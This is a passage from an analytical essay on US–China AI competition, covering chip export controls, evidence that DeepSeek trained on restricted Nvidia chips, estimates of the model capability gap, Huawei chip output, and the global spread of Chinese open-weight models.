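David Sacks and Jensen Huang put more weight on markets than on ingenuity. Sacks, as White House AI adviser, backed H200 sales as a way to bring American competition into Huawei's home market. Less than a week after Trump announced the sales, Sacks said China had worked out the strategy and was rejecting the chip in favour of domestic ones, according to Financial Express' *China Is Rejecting H200s Claims White House Official* (2025). Nvidia still had no revenue from H200 sales in China in May 2026, according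 to Caixin Global's *Nvidia still not sure it can sell H200 chips in China* (2026). Huang expected Beijing to allow imports eventually. Until it does, the policy can't weaken Huawei, as Sacks hoped, or strengthen the Chinese military, as Pottinger feared.

Huang, who runs Nvidia, has spent years arguing that America gains when his company sells to China. In November 2025 he told the Financial Times that China was "going to win the AI race". He then softened this, saying China was "nanoseconds behind" and America had to win by "winning developers worldwide", according to ThePrint's *How much of Silicon Valley is built on Chinese AI?*. The idea is that developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software will find it hard to leave, which keeps Huawei from getting the customers it needs to improve.

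Huang has a large commercial interest in China. Nvidia earned $17 billion from Chinese customers in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. In October 2025, Huang said Nvidia's share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from about 95% to zero, according to Counterpoint Research's *NVIDIA GPUs Fit into China AI Chip Self-sufficiency Plan*. He may still be right about Chinese strength, but his estimates deserve more checking than most.

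Huang's job became part of the dispute in November 2026, when Nvidia's board dismissed him and reinstated him 11 days later after hearing from senior US officials. Trump said he had felt strongly that Huang should return. Huang then told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary on his testimony, valued the restricted Nvidia chips held by Chinese companies and the Chinese military at $10 billion.

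Kaushik rejected this case when Sacks made it for the H20. Yet his plan for Kenya and other "swing states" relies on the same premise as Huang's argument, that early adopters tend to stay. Kaushik has not explained in any known statement why early adoption would hold Kenyan developers but not Chinese ones. His best reply is probably that Beijing can order its companies to switch to Huawei and pay for the move, which Nairobi has no reason to do.

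### Doubts about the race

Kyle Chan, a China analyst at Brookings, argues that viewing AI competition as a contest to build the most powerful model misses most of what Beijing wants. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers wanted AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and were not trying to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as people across most tasks. He acknowledged that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, so his claim is about the government and the industry as a whole.

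Chan thought the United States would win a contest decided by computing power alone. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. He thought the controls had slowed Chinese developers but might speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer run. According to an industry estimate he cited, Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025. Foreign chips therefore still had more than half the market, so Huang's "zero" can only refer to advanced chips late in the year.

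Chan still supported strict limits on technology for the Chinese military and on cutting-edge chips, but thought most of the effort should go into energy, research and open models at home. He and Kaushik wanted nearly the same thing on open models, but Chan also addressed a problem Kaushik had not resolved, which is that American companies earn more from closed models. He suggested that the government offer them financial or other incentives to release strong open ones.

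His account of Chinese aims also strengthens Kaushik's point about denying China an ecosystem, which is a better reason to withhold the H20 than the argument about supercomputers.

In January 2025, Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, and Alvin Graylin argued in MIT Technology Review that a US–China AI arms race could have no winners. Graylin, who has spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, developed the case alone in 2026 in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He argued that the race has no finish line, because rivals soon copy any advance in software. He wanted to narrow export controls to military uses and weapons of mass destruction, and to open talks with China on AI safety.

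Graylin used a model from game theory called the stag hunt. Two hunters who cooperate catch a stag and eat for a month. Either can catch hares alone and eat for a week, but one who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Graylin compared superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to the stag and everyday uses of AI to the hares, with America hunting the stag alone. In this game, a hunter who pursues the stag alone fails by definition, but Graylin gives no reason why building superintelligence should take two countries. The model works better for controlling such a system safely, because one country's caution may be useless if the other is reckless.

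Graylin also disputed that Chinese AI is an arm of the state. He said that DeepSeek released its models openly to attract researchers, and that neither the US nor the Chinese government knew much about its innovations before January 2025. This is where he disagrees most with Kaushik, who told senators that Beijing had ordered DeepSeek into AI. Graylin slightly overstates Washington's ignorance, since Kaushik had praised DeepSeek's published results at the same Senate hearing. Graylin also accepts that the Chinese state can direct these companies when it thinks vital interests are at stake, which is much of what worries Kaushik.

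Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told a U.S. House committee in June 2025 that there were two races. One was for commercial and military advantage, and he wanted America to win it. The other was a race to superintelligence that he said "cannot be won – only survived". He proposed a narrow dialogue with Beijing about superintelligence alone, and perhaps a treaty if each side could verify what the other was doing.

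Kaushik would probably accept most of Beall's programme for the first race, which includes protecting American technology and deploying it abroad. His position on the second race is less clear. He wants the US to arrive first and keep a compounding lead, which would be dangerous if Beall is right about superintelligence, but Kaushik was talking about AI competition in general. In his Senate testimony, he said government testing of AI models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks was critical to national security. That shows concern about dangerous AI, but he has made no known statement for or against government talks with China.

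### More than one scale

Analysts' views on chips fit fairly well on a single line from "hawk" to "engagement-minded", with Pottinger near one end and Graylin near the other, but their views on many other issues fit it poorly.

| | Chips for China | Open-weight models | Talks with Beijing on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaushik | Opposed H20 sales | Spread American ones abroad | No known statement |
| Pottinger | Reverse the H200 decision | Chinese ones rest partly on theft | Not covered in his testimony |
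| Chan | Keep limits on the best chips | Pay American companies to release more | Yes, on safety |
| Graylin | Restrict only for military and weapons risks | American companies should release more | Yes, on safety |
| Beall | Stop the Chinese military buying US technology | Objects to Chinese military downloads | Yes, on superintelligence |

Beall is the hardest to classify. He is more open to diplomacy than Kaushik has been in his statements, but he complained that Chinese military researchers "freely buy, steal, download, and then weaponize" American technology. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so Kaushik's plan to flood the world with American models is more permissive here than Beall's position.

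Analysts split along different lines on talent. In his testimony, Pottinger counted it as a Chinese strength that many of China's AI engineers had trained in the United States. Kaushik sees the same people as recruits America should try to keep. He told the Senate that a blanket ban on employing people from particular countries would be "counterproductive to our national security mission". That position would sound like support for engagement with China if it came from someone with softer views on chips.

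## What the evidence says about the points in dispute

### DeepSeek's chips and military ties

DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, and its engineering fits that account. Allen's CSIS report cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who noticed that many of DeepSeek's methods are ideal for chips with slow connections, which is the H800's weakness. But DeepSeek could have trained V3 on H800s and still owned better chips. SemiAnalysis counted 50,000 Nvidia chips of the Hopper generation at DeepSeek and its parent: at least 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 H100s, which Nvidia could never legally sell in China.

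The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote in its 16 April 2025 report that DeepSeek "reportedly" used tens of thousands of chips "currently restricted" from export to China, according to the law firm Mintz's summary, *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek*. "Currently restricted" includes chips that DeepSeek could have bought lawfully before the rules changed. Washington did not bar the H800 until October 2023 or restrict the H20 until April 2025. By SemiAnalysis's count, those two models account for 40,000 of the 50,000 chips.

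Two days later, University of Virginia researchers reported in *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) that they had found no technical evidence that DeepSeek had evaded the controls. They calculated that its methods could produce the efficiency it reported on the hardware it named. But they warned that it was very hard to work backwards from a finished model to the chips used to make it, so their result doesn't clear the company. They suggested watching power consumption, materials and staffing instead.

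In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which succeeded the Hopper generation and which Washington does not allow into China. The official thought the chips were probably in a DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia and expected the company to remove technical signs of their use, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Herald. The official would not explain how the government got the information.

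Will DePue presented technical evidence in November in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Every model starts as a huge set of random numbers, which training then adjusts, and faint traces of the starting numbers survive in the finished weights. Chips with different numbers of processor cores leave different patterns. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of starting seeds and layouts for ones that reproduced the traces. DeepSeek V3 matched Nvidia's Hopper chips, while both versions of DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, matched Blackwell, as did recent models from Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group.

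This is by far the best evidence on the question. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Sigma measures how far a result stands out from random variation. Chance alone should produce a best match of about 8 sigma, and the weakest match among the six Chinese models was 49. The fingerprint identifies only the chip that created the starting numbers, so DeepSeek could have done the training on other chips, though it would be odd to use scarce Blackwells just for that first step.

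The method can't distinguish an H800 from an H100 or H200, so DeepSeek's account of V3 remains plausible but unconfirmed. It also can't show where the V4 chips were, which matters because smuggling them into Inner Mongolia would mean the controls failed at the border, while renting them in another country may have broken no export rule in force at the time. The public evidence that they were in China comes from anonymous sources, through the official's statement and earlier press reports. In December 2025, for example, The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwells.

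DePue estimated that V4-Pro, the larger version, took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells over two to three months, though his full range runs from 750 to 6,000. The narrower range is close to the number of H800s DeepSeek reported for V3, but each Blackwell is far more powerful. Both sides can cite this evidence, because DeepSeek evidently thought the best American chips were worth considerable trouble to get, as Kaushik would expect, but the controls did not stop it from getting them.

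Evidence of military ties is weaker. Kaushik said in June 2025 that there were documented links between DeepSeek and the PLA, but the four main findings Mintz lists from the House report concern user data sent to China, censorship, distillation and chips. The committee also traced user data to infrastructure connected with China Mobile, a state telecoms company the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. China Mobile has around a billion customers, so this connection shows little about DeepSeek.

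Three weeks after Kaushik's interview, a senior US official made a stronger allegation, telling Reuters that DeepSeek was supporting Chinese military and intelligence operations. The official said the company's name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry. Reuters could not verify the records. A mention may mean only that a military institute wanted to run DeepSeek's free model weights, which it could do without the company's help. The official also said DeepSeek had provided services to PLA research institutions, which would be a real tie to the military, but published no proof. Kaushik's further claim that someone had removed the evidence from the internet remains unsupported.

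### Scarce compute and the gap with American models

The most careful estimate of the gap comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier in April. CAISI borrowed a statistical method from school testing, which treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

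p<sub>ij</sub> = σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has an even chance of solving it. Fitting this to all the results gives each model one score. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On CAISI's scale, the difference between V4 and GPT-5.5 means more than twelve times the odds of solving a given task.

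V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics, scoring 97% to its 100% on one test. It did much worse on tasks that developers could not have seen in advance. On a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 was level with American models only two months old. CAISI is not disinterested, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek was free to choose its benchmarks afterwards.

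Other estimates are broadly similar. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put V4-Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Fist's estimate for DeepSeek in early 2025 was about eight months. So the American lead has lasted, but it has not compounded as Kaushik wanted, at least in months. If progress is speeding up, the difference in ability can still grow while the lag in months stays the same.

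Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, led some analysts to declare that China had closed the AI gap with the United States. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In a ranking based on users' votes for the output they prefer, K3 came first in front-end coding (building the part of a website that visitors see). But on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics, it solved about 39% of the problems, while some American models solved close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

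Hacking tests produced a similar gap. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks in which a model had to exploit flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 of them on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average and the American models 28.5. According to the essay *On Kimi K3*, a preliminary overall score put K3 exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. K3 was a very good model that arrived about when expected, but it had not caught up on the hardest tasks.

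This evidence does not show that a shortage of chips caused the gap. Liang, DeepSeek's founder, said Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results, which CSIS attributes to using the H800 instead of the H100. But Chinese developers also rented, smuggled and stockpiled American chips, so their released models do not show what they could have done under effective controls. A small gap might mean that computing power matters less than Kaushik thinks, or that Chinese companies had more of it than the rules were meant to allow.

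Distillation also makes it harder to tell how much of China's lag comes from a shortage of chips. American companies used enormous amounts of computing power to build their models, and a Chinese developer that trains on the outputs gets some of the benefit without the chips. University of Virginia researchers thought DeepSeek had probably done this. Early versions of its model often answered "I'm ChatGPT" when asked what they were, although they could have learned that reply from text copied from the web. A developer that learns from a rival's model will also tend to stay a few months behind it, because it has to wait for the rival's releases. Distillation could therefore produce a steady lag of seven or eight months even if China had all the chips it wanted.

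In November 2026 the remote-access rule finally restricted rented chips, but OpenAI and Anthropic were making distillation harder at the same time, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. People familiar with the companies told Reuters that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had missed its November target for its next flagship model partly because of the safeguards against distillation, and that the new rule could delay the model into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

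These are anonymous forecasts from a week after the rule took effect. Companies that want the rule relaxed have a reason to describe it as harmful, although admitting weakness also makes it harder to raise money. One small early sign is that the hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, while Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Still, Moonshot expects to take twice as long without the chips, which suggests that chips matter and supports Kaushik and Pottinger more than the Brookings argument that scarcity leads to efficiency.

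The H200 decision provides much less evidence, because hardly any chips had shipped by May. In February, licence conditions were still delaying shipments.

### Huawei's output and the case for American sales

Kaushik said in June 2025 that TSMC had made about 2.9 million dies for Huawei, enough for 900,000 to a million Ascend chips. Allen's sources in government put the number at more than 2 million and identified them as dies for the Ascend 910B. The newer 910C uses two of these dies, and about 75% of the finished units survived the packaging process, in which the factory joins the dies to memory. The number of usable chips is therefore

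910C chips = dies ÷ 2 × 0.75

Kaushik's 2.9 million dies would make about 1.09 million chips, slightly more than he said, and Allen's 2 million would make 750,000. The two accounts are compatible if Kaushik was counting 910Cs. Huawei could make up to twice as many of the weaker 910B from the same dies.

His estimate that only 20% of Huawei's dies worked also matches Allen's figure for SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that makes them. Kaushik spoke a few months later and may have been repeating it. But China can make a lot of chips even at a 20% yield if the state is willing to pay for the waste. CSIS puts SMIC's production at 20,000 advanced wafers a month, with about 16 good dies on each. Those 320,000 dies are enough for 120,000 finished 910Cs a month, or over 1.4 million a year. The real number must be well below this because Huawei's phone processors need the same production line, and memory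 may run short too.

Kaushik put the lag at seven years for Huawei's server technology and seven to ten years for chip manufacturing. ASML's chief executive has said that denying China the most advanced lithography machines would leave it 10 to 15 years behind. The lag looks much shorter when measured by chip performance. DeepSeek reportedly found that, when running models, Huawei's 910C delivered about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) estimates how many times better Nvidia's GB300 is than the newer Ascend 950DT at different kinds of work.

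| Measure | GB300's advantage over one Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and speed | about 2 times |
| Raw computing power | about 5 times |
| Running models for users | about 3 times |
| Training frontier models | 8 to 10 times |

These figures are estimates from a model. They fit what Chinese companies have done, running models on Huawei chips and training their best ones on Nvidia chips. In a leaked talk to investors in July 2026, Liang said that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham thought these could plausibly handle all the company's user traffic and much of its post-training, but saw no proof that DeepSeek had used them for V4's main training run. DePue's Blackwell fingerprint makes it look unlikely that they were used for that run. According to TechNode, a Chinese technology news site, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Ascend 950 chips already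 handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model.

Chinese chips can also train a large model from start to finish. Meituan, a delivery company, said it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. A common rule of thumb puts the calculations needed for training at six times the active parameters times the number of training tokens:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup>

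Cunningham found that this could be done in about 33 days on chips like the Ascend 910B. DePue independently found no Nvidia fingerprint in LongCat's weights. But LongCat performs far below the frontier. Cunningham estimates that a training run on the scale of K3's would take about seven weeks on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs and about five days on 50,000 GB300s.

China's bigger problem is that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has plenty of electricity, but Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that it had only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Kaushik's broad judgement that Huawei is weak has therefore held up better than his dismissal of its servers.

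Sacks and Huang argue that selling American chips to China would keep Huawei weak. That depends on whether Huawei is short of customers or short of chips. If it lacks customers, each H200 sold in China costs it an order and some of the money and engineering help it needs to improve. If it already sells everything it can make, the H200 mostly adds to China's total computing power. Horinger and the trouble Chinese companies took to get Blackwells both point to a shortage of chips.

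Past sales also weaken Sacks and Huang's argument. Nvidia reportedly shipped a million H20s to China in 2024, and Huawei improved its chips anyway. Their best evidence is DeepSeek, which in early 2025 judged Huawei's software to be years away from usable and now runs live traffic on Huawei's chips. It might have adopted those chips more slowly with a reliable supply from Nvidia. I expect H200 sales to help Chinese AI companies more than they hurt Huawei over the next year or two, but the longer-term effect on Chinese chipmaking is much harder to predict.

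### Users abroad

Chinese open-weight models are now very popular. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers, who accounted for about 16%. Downloads are a crude measure of use, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly and one copy can serve a million people.

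Traffic is a better guide. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, was sending about 1.1 trillion tokens a day to DeepSeek's three leading models in mid-2026, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham. They put DeepSeek's total paid demand at 3 to 10 trillion. These figures do not show where the users are, which matters for Kaushik's "swing states". Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek use in Africa was two to four times higher than in other regions. That fits his worry about Kenya, but it does not show that DeepSeek is used more than ChatGPT there.

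Price explains much of the appeal. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, compared using a frontier model for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods" and said cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less, as reported in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The saving is smaller when the American alternative is also cheap. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, which is about equally capable, and found V4 cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. American companies could compete at that level, but GPT-5.4 mini is closed, so Kenyan developers can't adapt it.

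The US government has accepted part of Kaushik's diagnosis. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) notes that the American and Chinese governments' AI action plans both call for open models, but argues that the United States needs to support its own more strongly. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to export complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications, with help from federal lenders. There is no known loan from the Development Finance Corporation or the Export-Import Bank for spreading an American open-weight model abroad.

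The newest open models may make such loans more useful. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1, so few companies in Nairobi could run it on their own machines. Most will have to rent it from a data centre, which a federal lender could help pay for.
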